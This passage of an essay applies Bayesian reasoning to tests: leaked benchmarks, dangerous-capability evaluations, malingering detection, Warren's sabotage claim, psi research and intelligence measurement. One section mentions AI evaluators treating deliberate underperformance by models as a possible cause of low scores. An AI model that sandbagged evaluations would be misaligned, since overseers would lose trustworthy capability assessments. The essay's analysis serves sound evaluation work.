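| 5 | 83% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 53% | over 99.99% |

After three witnesses, each further identification makes guilt less likely. Witnesses are so unreliable that ten of them would hardly ever agree in a fair line-up, even about a guilty suspect. When ten do agree, the line-up was almost certainly biased, and identifications from a biased line-up are no evidence of guilt or innocence. The probability of guilt therefore falls back towards the original 50% but never below it.

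The same thing happens to the lower bound from a perfect score. In the 100-question example, full marks favoured an ability of 4 over an ability of 2 by a factor of about 50,000. If there is a 1% chance that the questions leaked, and anyone who has seen them gets full marks, the chance of full marks rises to about 17% for a taker at 4 and to 1% for a taker at 2, so the factor drops to about 17. A small doubt about leaks therefore removes most of the evidence a perfect score provides, and adding questions from the same leaked set cannot restore it.

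### Telling the causes of a high score apart

Testers can often find out why a score is high by changing the questions. If the explanations are the only ones at work, they predict different results:

| Cause of the high score | New questions of the same kind | Old questions with details changed | Different tasks that need the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability itself | still high | still high | still high |
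| Leaked answers | lower | lower | lower |
| Practice on similar questions | still high | still high | lower |
| Lenient marking | still high with the same marking | still high with the same marking | lower with strict marking |

New private questions are the most direct check for leaks, but they have to be as hard as the old ones and of the same type. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and most models' 50% horizons hardly change when METR leaves those out. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, but METR attributes the fall to high scores on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and considers those scores legitimate. The model may be especially good at that kind of task, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the public tasks had leaked into its training data.

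Testers need new questions similar to the old ones to check for leaks, and dissimilar ones to check for the effects of practice. For the latter, the ARC Prize Foundation now recommends private questions that differ in kind from anything public. A benchmark with only one type of private question can detect leaks or the effects of practice, but probably not both.

Changing the details of an old question takes less work than writing a new one. For example, an evaluator could change the function name that a programming problem requires and state the new name clearly in the description. A model that is solving the problem should use the new name, while one that is reproducing the published fix may use the old one.

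The broadest check is whether the skill transfers to other work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

A model may do poorly on new tasks even if its original scores reflected a real capability. It may do badly on office work because the instructions are unclear or tools are missing, just as the elephants may have failed because their mirror was badly placed. It may also have the capability that the benchmark measured but lack others that the job requires. Hong's results are good evidence that high benchmark scores don't guarantee good work, but they can't show which of these reasons applies.

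### Acting as if the capability were present

Evaluators often want to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They can do this with a test that is easier than the dangerous task itself. If a model can't answer basic laboratory questions, it probably can't guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. But once models pass it, the easier test can no longer rule out the capability.

Suppose every model with the dangerous capability passes such a test, 40% of models without it also pass, and a developer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model has the capability. A fail would lower that probability to zero, but a pass would raise it only to about 12%. The pass would be evidence for the capability, but the model would still most likely lack it.

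The developer may still be right to act as if the model had the capability. If safeguards cost 1 million dollars and would prevent 100 million dollars' worth of harm from a model with the capability, they are worth installing whenever the probability that the model has it is above 1%. At 12%, the developer should install them. If they cost 20 million dollars, the probability would have to be above 20%, so on these figures the developer should do without them, even though the evidence is the same.

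Anthropic reasoned this way when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protection against theft and stronger filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its policy required these measures for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make such weapons. Anthropic said in its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, that it had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this. It called the step precautionary and provisional, and took it because it could no longer clearly rule the ability out, as it had for every earlier model.

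By 2026 saturation had affected tests for other capabilities too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report it published with the model that February, considered whether the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had saturated most of the automated tests Anthropic used to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could become such a replacement within three months. People who work with a model every day may notice weaknesses that a test misses, but these employees worked for the company that wanted to release it.

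METR (2026) faced a similar problem in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading-edge research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgment partly on the trend across earlier models and on information from Anthropic. It had also seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR added that a more confident judgment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

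## Failing on purpose, and arguments that no result can count against

Some people have good reasons to fail a test. A woman suing over a car crash may want to appear to have memory loss, and a murder suspect may want the police to think he remembers nothing of the killing. AI evaluators also treat deliberate underperformance as a possible reason for a low score. A low score from someone who may be pretending is usually hard to interpret, but psychologists have a kind of test on which a very low score shows that the person has the knowledge they say they lack.

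### Scoring worse than a guesser

In a forced-choice test, the subject chooses between two answers to every question and has to guess if they don't know. *A Bayesian Latent Group Analysis for Detecting Poor Effort* (Ortega, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2012) traces the test's use for detecting faked disabilities to 1975, when Pankratz, Fausti and Peed tested a young patient who had repeatedly sought compensation for his disabilities, including deafness. Suppose a tester plays a sound on half the trials and asks each time whether there was one. A deaf person will be right about half the time. Someone who is wrong much more than half the time must be hearing the sounds.

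The chance that a guesser gets exactly *k* of 50 two-choice questions right is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from 50, divided by 2⁵⁰. Adding these chances for scores from 0 to 17 gives about 1.6%. The chance of 10 or fewer right answers is about one in 84,000.

To turn a low score into a likelihood ratio, we also need to know how often pretenders score that low. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, summarise experiments in which volunteers pretended to have an impairment. About 40% avoided the right answers, and 45% to 50% mixed right and wrong answers to look like guessers. Suppose that everyone who avoids the right answers scores 17 or less, and that all other pretenders do no better or worse than guessers. Someone who starts out 40% sure that a claimant is pretending should then change their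 belief as follows:

| Pretenders who avoid right answers | Likelihood ratio of 17 or fewer right | Belief after 17 or fewer | Belief after 18 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25 | 94% | 29% |
| 10% | 7 | 82% | 38% |
| 1% | 1.6 | 52% | 40% |

The lower rows may be closer to real life. *Quantitative measures of memory malingering on the Wechsler Memory Scale* (Langeluddecke and Lucas, 2003) puts the share of pretenders who score below chance at less than 30%. In *From "below chance" to "a single error is one too many"* (Erdodi, 2023), none of 470 patients scored below chance on either of two memory tests, though many were presumably not pretending. Getting about half the answers right is therefore only weak evidence that a claimant who says they remember nothing is telling the truth.

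Binder and Chafetz (2017), in *Determination of the smoking gun of intent*, argue for a looser standard. They would count a score as below chance if a guesser would score that low at most 20% of the time, rather than 5%. This would raise the cut-off on a 50-question test to 21. But 16% of guessers score 21 or less, so the likelihood ratio would drop from 25 to about 3 on the assumptions in the table's top row.

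### Pretenders who imitate guessing

When people try to produce a random sequence of two options, they switch between them about 60% of the time instead of 50%. Orthey and colleagues used this to look for people who fake an inability by aiming for a score near 50%. They asked volunteers with normal colour vision to fake red-green blindness on a test that told them, 100 times, to pick the green square from a red and a green one. They compared the 73 who said they had mixed right and wrong answers with computer-simulated guessers.

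On the ordinary version of the test, a randomly chosen pretender's switching looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen guesser's about 69% of the time, where 50% would mean that switching didn't help to tell them apart. On another version, the squares were faded to different degrees. Fading makes no difference to someone who can't tell the colours apart, but 28% of the pretenders gave right answers significantly more or less often as the colours faded, compared with 5% of the simulated guessers. This pattern therefore has a likelihood ratio of nearly 6, even when the total score is exactly half.

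Pretenders also seem to do worse when a task looks harder. Hiscock and Hiscock (1989) suspected a patient of faking memory loss and asked him to remember a five-digit number, then pick it out from two after 5, 10 or 15 seconds. A five-year-old could do this at all three delays. The patient scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after 10 and 15. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) reports a similar tendency among 1,032 people undergoing forensic assessments. On two of the three tests compared, the sections that seemed harder produced more scores below chance.

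The Test of Memory Malingering relies on this mistake. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes how the subject looks at 50 line drawings, then sees each one next to a new drawing and has to say which is familiar. The test looks difficult, but most people with real memory problems do well on it. All 40 patients with dementia in Erdodi's study scored above chance on this test and a similar one. Other patients scored at chance, and all of them had failed at least two other checks on whether they were trying.

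A score near 50% is therefore strong evidence of pretending on these easy tests, though not on a test about an event the subject may truly have forgotten. But it mainly shows that the subject wasn't trying, and doesn't establish how good their memory is. A score far below 50% is direct evidence of memory, because the subject had to recognise the drawings to avoid them so consistently.

### Twenty questions about a killing

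*Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) describes a man who said he could not remember stabbing his girlfriend to death. Forensic scientists reconstructed the killing from blood spatter and other physical evidence, and the police kept the details from him and his lawyer. Examiners then wrote 25 two-choice questions, such as how many wounds were to the chest and how many to the neck.

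They also asked ten forensic psychologists to pick the more plausible answer to each question, and dropped five questions because one answer seemed more likely than the other. This check matters because someone with no memory of an event will tend to choose plausible answers. If guessers chose the wrong answer 60% of the time on a 50-question test, they would score 17 or lower about 24% of the time instead of 1.6%, and such a score would be much weaker evidence of memory.

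The man got 14 of the remaining 20 questions wrong. Someone guessing would do that badly just under 6% of the time, and Jelicic concludes from this that there was a less than 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine. But this confuses the probability of the score given amnesia with the probability of amnesia given the score. On the assumptions in the table's top row, the likelihood ratio is about 7.5 in favor of pretending. Someone who was 50% sure beforehand that the man was pretending should still think there is a 12% chance that he wasn't, and someone who was 20% sure should think there is a 35% chance.

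There was other evidence against him. He had not been drinking or taking drugs, he reported no fragments of memory, and he scored 32 on a questionnaire about improbable symptoms, where a score of 17 is already suspicious. He also had a motive, since amnesia can make a killing look unplanned and so reduce the sentence. A motive matters because it makes pretending more likely even before the test result is considered. If 1,000 people with no memory of an event and no reason to lie took a 50-question test, about 16 of them would score 17 or less by chance.

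A subject who misunderstood the instructions and chose the wrong answer every time would also score far below half. That score would still show that they knew the answers, but not that they were lying, so motive matters more for proving deceit than for proving memory.

The examiners could also have got a result that favoured the suspect. In the table, any score of 18 or more makes pretending less likely, if only slightly. No result could count against some other arguments for a hidden capability.

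### Earl Warren and the missing saboteurs

In February 1942, less than three months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, a congressional committee held hearings in San Francisco about people from enemy countries and their descendants. Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, wanted the army to have the power to remove Japanese Americans from the coast. There had been no sabotage in California since the war began, and Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" (*Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren*).

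He had a reason for saying so. If there had been scattered acts of sabotage, the authorities would have been on the alert, and a major operation would have become impossible. Competent saboteurs would therefore do nothing until the day of an attack, whereas angry individuals acting alone would probably not wait. Suppose Warren had started with these probabilities:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of no sabotage so far | Probability after |
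|---|---|---|---|
| An organised plot | 20% | 95% | 23% |
| Saboteurs acting alone | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| No saboteurs | 60% | 100% | 72% |

On these numbers, the absence of sabotage makes an organised plot slightly more likely, raising its probability from 20% to about 23%, because it nearly rules out saboteurs acting alone. If there are any saboteurs, the probability that they are organised rises from 50% to 83%, so Warren could reasonably say that any sabotage still to come would be coordinated. But the probability that there are no saboteurs rises more than the probability of a plot, from 60% to 72%.

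Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* criticises Warren for treating the absence of sabotage as confirmation of a plot. It points out that there might be no sabotage even if there is a plot, but that sabotage is even more likely to be absent if there is no plot. This comparison is right. Warren's argument was better as a claim about when sabotage would happen than about whether it would, but he didn't separate the two. He said "the only reason" California had escaped disaster was that the enemy had set a different date, which left out the possibility that nobody was planning anything.

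He also gave no date for the attack, speaking only of "an invisible deadline". If he had said that the plot had a 10% chance of striking in any given month, a year without an attack would have had only a 28% chance of happening if the plot existed. Someone who was 50% sure of the plot at the start of that year should have been 22% sure at the end. Without an estimate like this, no length of time without an attack could count against his claim.

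Warren reasoned the same way about the lack of informants. He had asked roughly 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese person had ever given them information about disloyalty, and none could recall a case. He found this "almost unbelievable", although people who knew of no disloyalty would have had nothing to report. He added that officials could judge the loyalty of Germans and Italians but not of Japanese Americans, which meant that nothing a loyal Japanese American did could change his mind.

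According to a history on the National Park Service website, the government conceded at every point that it had no evidence of sabotage or spying by people of Japanese descent on the West Coast at that time. In a passage quoted by the magazine VQR, Warren later wrote that it had been wrong to act "without positive evidence of disloyalty".

### Psychic powers that avoid being tested

Parapsychologists study psi, their word for supposed abilities such as reading hidden cards or moving objects by thought. Their promising results have tended to disappear when they repeat the experiments. Kennedy (2003) argues that psi may be "actively evasive", meaning that something stops it from appearing reliably. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *James E Kennedy*, he helped to expose a fraud early in his career and became an influential critic of his field's methods.

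His best evidence is that psi research seems to fail in a pattern. Results get worse as researchers learn more, whereas he argues they should stay about the same or improve if psi were merely weak and hard to control. In seven series of studies, the average effect shrank by 90% after someone published a summary of the results. Some subjects went from scoring significantly above chance to significantly below it. One group correctly forecast silver prices nine times in a row, then got eight out of nine forecasts wrong in a later attempt.

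Parapsychologists call scores below chance "psi-missing". The logic resembles that of the memory tests, since someone who keeps avoiding the right card must have some information about it. But if unusually low scores count as evidence of psi as well as unusually high ones, a guesser is twice as likely to produce such evidence by luck. On 50 two-choice questions, a guesser will get either 17 or fewer right or 33 or more right about 3.3% of the time. If researchers also check ten independent patterns in the data, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one that does.

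Something like this may have happened at a Princeton University laboratory that had reported small effects on random-number machines for a decade. A large attempt to replicate the effects found nothing significant overall, but the researchers reported other patterns in the data. Although they had allowed for the number of patterns they checked, Kennedy notes that the patterns differed from earlier ones and were inconsistent across the three laboratories involved.

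Sceptics say that psi effects shrink because experimenters correct their early mistakes. Kennedy replies that effects have also shrunk when methods stayed the same, as in a project that tried to find land mines by psychic means. This is a fair reply, but luck can also explain such a decline. Suppose 100 people without psychic powers take a test that 5% of people pass by luck, and the experimenter retests only those who passed. About five people will take the test again, and probably none of them will pass. Their powers will seem to have vanished even though the test hasn't changed.

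Kennedy considers several explanations of why psi might be evasive, one of which is testable. If psi depends on what people want, sceptics may be suppressing it unknowingly, and effects should be stronger when fewer people hear about the results. Researchers could check this by varying how widely they share their findings. Kennedy doubts this explanation, however, and prefers the idea that a "higher consciousness" uses psi to create a sense of mystery. In *Response to letter on capricious psi* (2004), he concedes that in the worst case psi could lie outside experimental science.

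If psi always hides from experimenters, a failed experiment is no evidence for or against it, like a negative result from a test known to be broken. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to psi that experiments can detect and 1% to psi that always hides. If experiments rule out the detectable kind, the probability of the hidden kind rises only to about 1.1%, while the probability that psi exists in any form falls from 11% to about 1.1%.

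Kennedy himself makes the stronger claim that psi works for a while before it becomes evasive. Researchers can test this by registering every study before it starts and reporting all of them, as he now urges. If he is right, early results should be better than chance, even if later ones are not.

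## Capabilities for which no agreed test has been built

Parapsychologists agree that a test would succeed if someone named hidden cards more often than chance would predict. But psychologists have studied some much more ordinary abilities, such as getting on with people, for decades without agreeing on how to test them. What we can conclude about those abilities from this lack of agreement depends partly on what makes a test valid.

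*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is a valid test of temperature because heat makes mercury expand. Correlation is not enough for validity. Children's shoe sizes correlate with how well they read because both increase with age, but reading ability has no effect on foot size. The paper therefore recommends studying how an attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

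### What a missing test implies

On this definition, a valid test of something can exist only if the thing itself exists, but a thing can exist without a valid test. In 1600 nobody had a valid test for blood pressure or for witchcraft. Only blood pressure was real, and Stephen Hales measured it in a horse in the eighteenth century. Someone in 1600 who knew only that both lacked a valid test could not have told which one was real.

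The lack of a valid test for a capability can't be evidence that the capability exists. If the capability doesn't exist, it is certain to have no valid test, and if it does exist, the chance of having none can't be higher than that. Suppose someone is 50% sure that a capability exists and then learns that it has no valid test. If researchers had a 60% chance of building one by now if the capability existed, that person's confidence should drop to 29%. If the chance was only 5%, because the problem is hard or few people have worked on it, it should drop to 49%.

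People usually observe the lack of an agreed test, which is different from the lack of a valid one. Experts can dispute a valid test or agree on a test for something unreal. *Truth and evidence in validity theory* gives the example of phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly gave off. Eighteenth-century chemists had strong evidence for their measurements of it, but it doesn't exist. So a lack of agreement, like the discovery that a test is broken, is evidence for an attribute only if it is more likely when the attribute exists than when it doesn't.

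In *Measuring the Nonexistent*, Zhao (2023) objects to requiring that an attribute exist before a test of it can be valid. A company may use a customer survey to predict whether a change in its service will raise profits. If the predictions come true, Zhao sees no reason to deny that the survey is valid, even if nobody has a theory of what customer satisfaction is. On this view, which draws on Michael Kane's work, a test is valid for a particular use. Zhao also argues that measurement often involves decisions as well as discoveries. In the late nineteenth century, campaigners in the United States argued that a wife's housework was labour and gave her a claim to the family's property, a question that closer observation of housework could not have settled.

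Zhao is probably right that people often call a test valid when they mean it is useful. A test that is valid in this sense doesn't show that an attribute exists. The lack of such a test means only that we have no useful score, so it gives us no reason to infer that the attribute exists.

### Whether abilities come in amounts

An ability may be real without being a quantity. Geologists rank minerals by which one scratches which, and the usual scale gives corundum a 9 and diamond a 10. Unlike lengths in metres, these numbers show only the order, so the difference between 9 and 10 is not the same amount of hardness as the difference between 2 and 3.

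*Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) divides measurement into two tasks. Scientists must show that an attribute is a quantity and build procedures for estimating how much of it there is. *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) accuses psychologists of skipping the first task and hiding the omission. Many of them follow S. S. Stevens in defining measurement as assigning numerals to things "according to rules", a definition under which numbering players' shirts counts as measuring the players. Michell blames the desire to look scientific and the need for research grants.

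*Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2004) replies that the charge of pathological science applies to classical test theory, which treats a score as a true score plus random error, but is largely irrelevant to item response theory. Researchers can check that theory's predictions about who will get which questions right. *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (Michell, 2004) answers that the charge was against psychologists, not their models. Michell's 2008 article adds that a good fit between model and data proves little, because test builders throw out the questions that don't fit. With enough effort, they could find questions to fit almost any model.

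This last point is strong, but Michell's challenge doesn't affect many questions about capabilities. The question of whether someone can follow a conversation in Mandarin has an answer even if skill in Mandarin doesn't come in units. The challenge matters more for claims that one person or machine is as intelligent as another, which require at least that intelligence can be ranked. Under some models of ability, not everyone can be ranked. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) describes a model that treats ability as a list of skills, each of which a person either has or lacks. The sum 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. If one child can only add and another can only subtract, both will fail it, and neither has more ability than the other.

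### Social intelligence

In *Intelligence and Its Uses* (1920), the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed three kinds of intelligence: mechanical, for handling things; abstract, for handling ideas and symbols; and social, for understanding and managing other people. A factory's best mechanic might fail as a foreman for lack of social intelligence. Thorndike thought psychologists could already measure abstract intelligence approximately, but that convenient tests of social intelligence "are hard to devise". A tester could show a child photographs of faces and ask which lady was worried, but Thorndike doubted that pictures could stand in for real people, who talk, gesture and take time to respond.

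He believed the ability existed because he thought anybody could see it in nurseries, barracks and salesrooms, not because it was hard to test.

Psychologists at George Washington University built a test of social intelligence in the 1920s. People taking it solved written social problems, remembered names and faces, and picked the best ending for a joke. Weis and Süß (2005) report in *Social Intelligence* that its scores correlated with verbal intelligence at up to 0.70, but there was no sign that they agreed with other measures of social intelligence. In 1937 Robert Thorndike and Saul Stein reviewed the attempts to measure social intelligence and concluded that this test relied so heavily on words and ideas that differences in abstract intelligence obscured any differences in social intelligence. Lee Cronbach wrote in the 1960 edition of his textbook on psychological testing that social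 intelligence remained "undefined and unmeasured".

The test results available in 1960 were good evidence against the tests but only slight evidence that the ability did not exist. Nearly all the tests were written, and a written test tends to favour people who are good with words, whatever else it measures.

J. P. Guilford's group at the University of Southern California then tried testing social intelligence with photographs, cartoons and recorded sounds. According to Maureen O'Sullivan, who worked on the project, the group built 23 tests and found the five separate factors it had predicted. In 1970 Cronbach accepted that at least one of these factors was clearly distinct. Yet by the early 1970s this research had almost stopped. In *History, Her Story*, Landy recalls asking O'Sullivan why. She answered, "I had a life to get on with." She also mentions clumsy video equipment, expensive photographs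 and a profession that had lost interest in hidden attributes. These reasons could hold whether or not social intelligence exists, so to the extent that they explain the lack of an agreed test, that lack is not evidence either way.

Later studies gave mixed results. In one, a version of Guilford's tests measured much the same thing as a vocabulary test. Studies in which researchers watched people in interviews better separated social from academic ability. Kang, Day and Meara (2005), in *Social and Emotional Intelligence*, describe one in which measures of social intelligence explained 18% of the differences in how well people handled an interview, while academic tests explained 13%.

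Kang and her co-authors give most weight to studies that measured several social and academic abilities, each in several ways. Correlations between social abilities ranged from 0.30 to 0.63, and those between social and academic abilities from 0.13 to 0.79. These ranges overlap too much to settle anything by themselves. But the researchers also tested three models that explained all the scores with a single ability, and none fitted the data. Most models that merged two social abilities into one also fitted worse.

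Academic tests seem to miss some social abilities, probably several. Eran Tal, a philosopher of measurement whom Zhao discusses, points out that when two measures disagree, it is often unclear whether one is inaccurate or they measure different things. Psychologists probably had trouble with social intelligence partly because they were looking for a single ability.

### Inhibition

The same uncertainty has divided psychologists who study inhibition, the ability to suppress a habitual response. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink when the word "red" appears in blue. In the flanker task, they report which way an arrow points while the arrows beside it point the other way. Both conflicts slow almost everyone down. If a single ability helps with both, people who slow down only a little on one task should do the same on the other, but the correlations between the two are often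 close to zero.

In a 2018 paper, *Should We Stop Thinking About Inhibition?*, Alodie Rey-Mermet, Miriam Gade and Klaus Oberauer tested young and older adults on 11 tasks meant to measure inhibition. Scores on the tasks correlated only weakly, although the researchers judged most of the tasks reliable. They came to doubt that inhibition is a single ability in which people differ.

Also in 2018, Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner offered another explanation in *The Reliability Paradox*. They gave people seven classic tasks twice, three weeks apart, and found that many people's scores changed a lot between sessions. The retest reliabilities ran from 0 to 0.82, and most were low. An effect like Stroop's becomes famous because nearly everyone shows it to a similar degree, which leaves only small differences between people. Random variation in reaction times easily hides those differences.

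Classical test theory shows how much noise can hide. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Random errors add to the variation on each task, but they don't make the two tasks vary together, so they shrink the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and both reliabilities are 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. Correcting with the formula can also raise an unwelcome correlation. If the George Washington test and the verbal test it resembled each had a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.70 would imply a true correlation of nearly 0.9.

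Suppose researchers test 50 people on two inhibition tasks and find a correlation of 0.1. They want to know whether one ability underlies both tasks, producing a true correlation of 0.5, or whether the true correlation is zero. If both tasks have a reliability of 0.4, the expected observed correlations are 0.2 and 0. The result falls halfway between them, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the result favours neither view. If both reliabilities are 0.9, the expected correlations are 0.45 and 0, and the same result favours no correlation by about 25 to 1.

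Jeffrey Rouder and his colleagues argue that most real data are noisy. Across 24 tasks, they estimated that one person's reaction times vary from trial to trial about eight times as much as the true effect varies from person to person. If so, a task with 100 trials of each kind has a reliability of only about 0.44, and 1,000 trials of each kind would raise it to about 0.89. Correcting the observed correlation for low reliability still leaves the true correlation uncertain. If 200 people give an observed correlation of 0.2 on tasks with reliabilities of 0.4, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.82.

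If Rey-Mermet and her colleagues are right that their tasks have reliabilities of 0.8, noise can't fully explain the low correlations between tasks, because a true correlation of 0.5 should still appear as 0.4. A decisive study would need a few hundred people to do a thousand or more trials of each kind on several tasks. If the correlations stayed near zero even though retests gave almost the same scores, a single ability could not explain much of the difference between people. If they rose to 0.4 or 0.5, the earlier failures to find a correlation would have been mostly due to noise.

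Even the first result wouldn't show that people can't suppress habitual responses. Nearly everyone who takes the Stroop task can name the ink color. Correlations measure only how people differ, so an ability that everyone had to the same degree would produce no correlation.

### Whether intelligence testing has failed for 150 years

Pesce writes that 150 years of serious effort have produced no consensus on what general intelligence is, "let alone how to measure it". The record supports the claim about definition much better than the claim about measurement.

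Early attempts to measure mental ability do look like failures. In the 1880s Francis Galton began measuring people's reaction times and the sharpness of their senses, hoping to find the basis of mental ability. In 1901 Clark Wissler reported that Columbia University students' results on similar tests hardly correlated with one another or with their grades. But Wissler took only a few reaction times from each student, and students at a selective university differ less in ability than people in general, both of which would have shrunk any correlation. In 1905 Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon got much more useful results in Paris from questions that tested memory, understanding and reasoning.

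Modern intelligence tests are very reliable. When adults retake the fourth edition of the Wechsler test, one of the most widely used, their overall scores correlate with their earlier ones at about 0.95, which almost no other psychological test matches.

Scores on the different parts of such tests are also positively correlated. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. When 2,450 Americans took the 13 parts of an earlier Wechsler test, the 78 correlations between pairs of parts were all positive and averaged about 0.5. Psychologists use correlations like these to calculate a general factor, a single number for each person that accounts for as much as possible of what the tests have in common.

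Intelligence test scores also persist into old age, so the tests must measure something lasting. On 1 June 1932, almost every 11-year-old in Scotland took the same intelligence test. Ian Deary and his colleagues later found hundreds of them living in and around Edinburgh, a group known as the Lothian Birth Cohort of 1921, and gave them the test again. The correlation between their scores at 11 and at 79 was 0.66. For the 106 people who took the test at 90, the correlation with their scores at 11 was 0.54. People who live to 90 and volunteer differ less from one another than the whole class of 1932 did, and adjusting for this raises the second correlation to 0.67.

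The tests have weaknesses. Average scores rose by roughly three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, and few psychologists believe that people became more intelligent at that rate. Scores are therefore better for comparing people of the same generation than for comparing grandparents with grandchildren. Coaching and cheating can also ruin a test. Pesce describes an economics class at Brown University that averaged 96 out of 100 on a take-home exam in 2026 and 48 on a final exam in the classroom, where students had no AI. This is good evidence that take-home exams no longer work, but the evidence depends on the classroom exam.

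### What the general factor is

Psychologists disagree about why the correlations are positive. Spearman proposed a common cause, something like a mental energy that every task draws on. If he was right, the general factor measures a real property of each person.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can correlate without a common cause. Suppose the mind has many small, independent elements, and each test uses a random half of them. Any two tests will then have about half their elements in common, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. That is close to the average correlation between subtests of the Wechsler test, even though nobody in this model has a general ability.

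Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in 2006. Abilities that start out unrelated may help one another grow, as when a child with a large vocabulary learns more from books and so gets better at reasoning. In a simple version with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural limit plus a quarter of the other's level. If the limits are unrelated and vary equally, the abilities correlate at 2 × 0.25 ÷ (1 + 0.25²), or 0.47.

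Since all three explanations predict positive correlations, finding more of them can't distinguish between the explanations. Studies that follow people over time may help. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and his colleagues reported that, among 785 people aged 14 to 25, those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this pattern, but a common cause could also contribute.

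On Borsboom and colleagues' account of validity, intelligence tests are valid tests of a common cause if there is one. If Thomson or van der Maas was right, the general factor is more like a stock market index. Everyone agrees on the index's value each evening, and it can help predict other things, but it isn't a single property of companies that makes their share prices rise.

People can therefore agree on a measurement while disagreeing about what it means. Thorndike illustrated this in 1920 with an imagined conversation in which one man defines intelligence as "thought-power", another as the ability to learn, and a third as quickness to understand, and somebody finds a counterexample to each. He still thought that a good set of tests could measure abstract intelligence approximately. Pesce's claim is fair if it means that psychologists still don't know what the general factor is, but the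 Scottish results refute it if it means that they have failed to measure anything. If general intelligence turns out not to be a single property even in people, that would be a reason to doubt that it ever existed, not a sign that it was too large for the tests.

### Thermometers that disagreed

Temperature is a more encouraging case, and the philosopher Hasok Chang tells its history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early thermometers measured how much a liquid expanded. Their makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water as 0 and 100 and divided the space between into equal parts. But liquids don't all expand in the same pattern, so thermometers that agreed at both ends disagreed in the middle:

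| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which liquid expanded evenly, physicists needed to know the true temperature, which required a thermometer they could already trust. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. Physicists argued about it from the eighteenth century until the middle of the nineteenth. It resembles the experimenters' regress in the search for gravitational waves.

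In the 1840s Victor Regnault found a way to judge thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air of different densities. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without referring to any particular substance. His experiments with James Joule suggested that air thermometers closely matched this scale.

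A shared cause is the best explanation of this agreement, as it is when biologists see the same spots through different kinds of microscope. But agreement is evidence only if it might not have occurred. The thermometers in the table agree at 0 and 100 only because their makers set them to. The real test was whether they agreed in between, and at first they didn't. Similarly, as Michell complains, a psychologist who keeps only the questions that agree with one another has guaranteed the agreement. If those questions also predict scores 79 years later, that is evidence, because the way they were chosen didn't guarantee it.

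The later agreement between thermometers was strong evidence that they had been responding to one property all along. Their earlier disagreement was not strong evidence of this, because a physicist in 1750 would have expected thermometers filled with different liquids to disagree whether temperature was real and the instruments were crude, or "temperature" was a loose word for several different things.

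People failed to measure temperature for generations and it turned out to be real, but this doesn't show that other properties that have resisted measurement are probably real too. Histories of measurement mostly describe properties that were eventually measured. A historian could fill a chapter with ten successes whether 10 or 90 of every 100 disputed properties had ended that way, and the chapter would leave out phlogiston, which turned out not to exist. A fairer sample would start with everything that scientists were trying to measure in, say, 1800, and count how many of those properties later got an agreed measure, how many turned out not to exist, and how many are still disputed.

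## Failing to find a test that tells humans and machines apart

People who disagree about what general intelligence is can still check whether humans and machines succeed at the same tasks. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI becomes "simply impossible".

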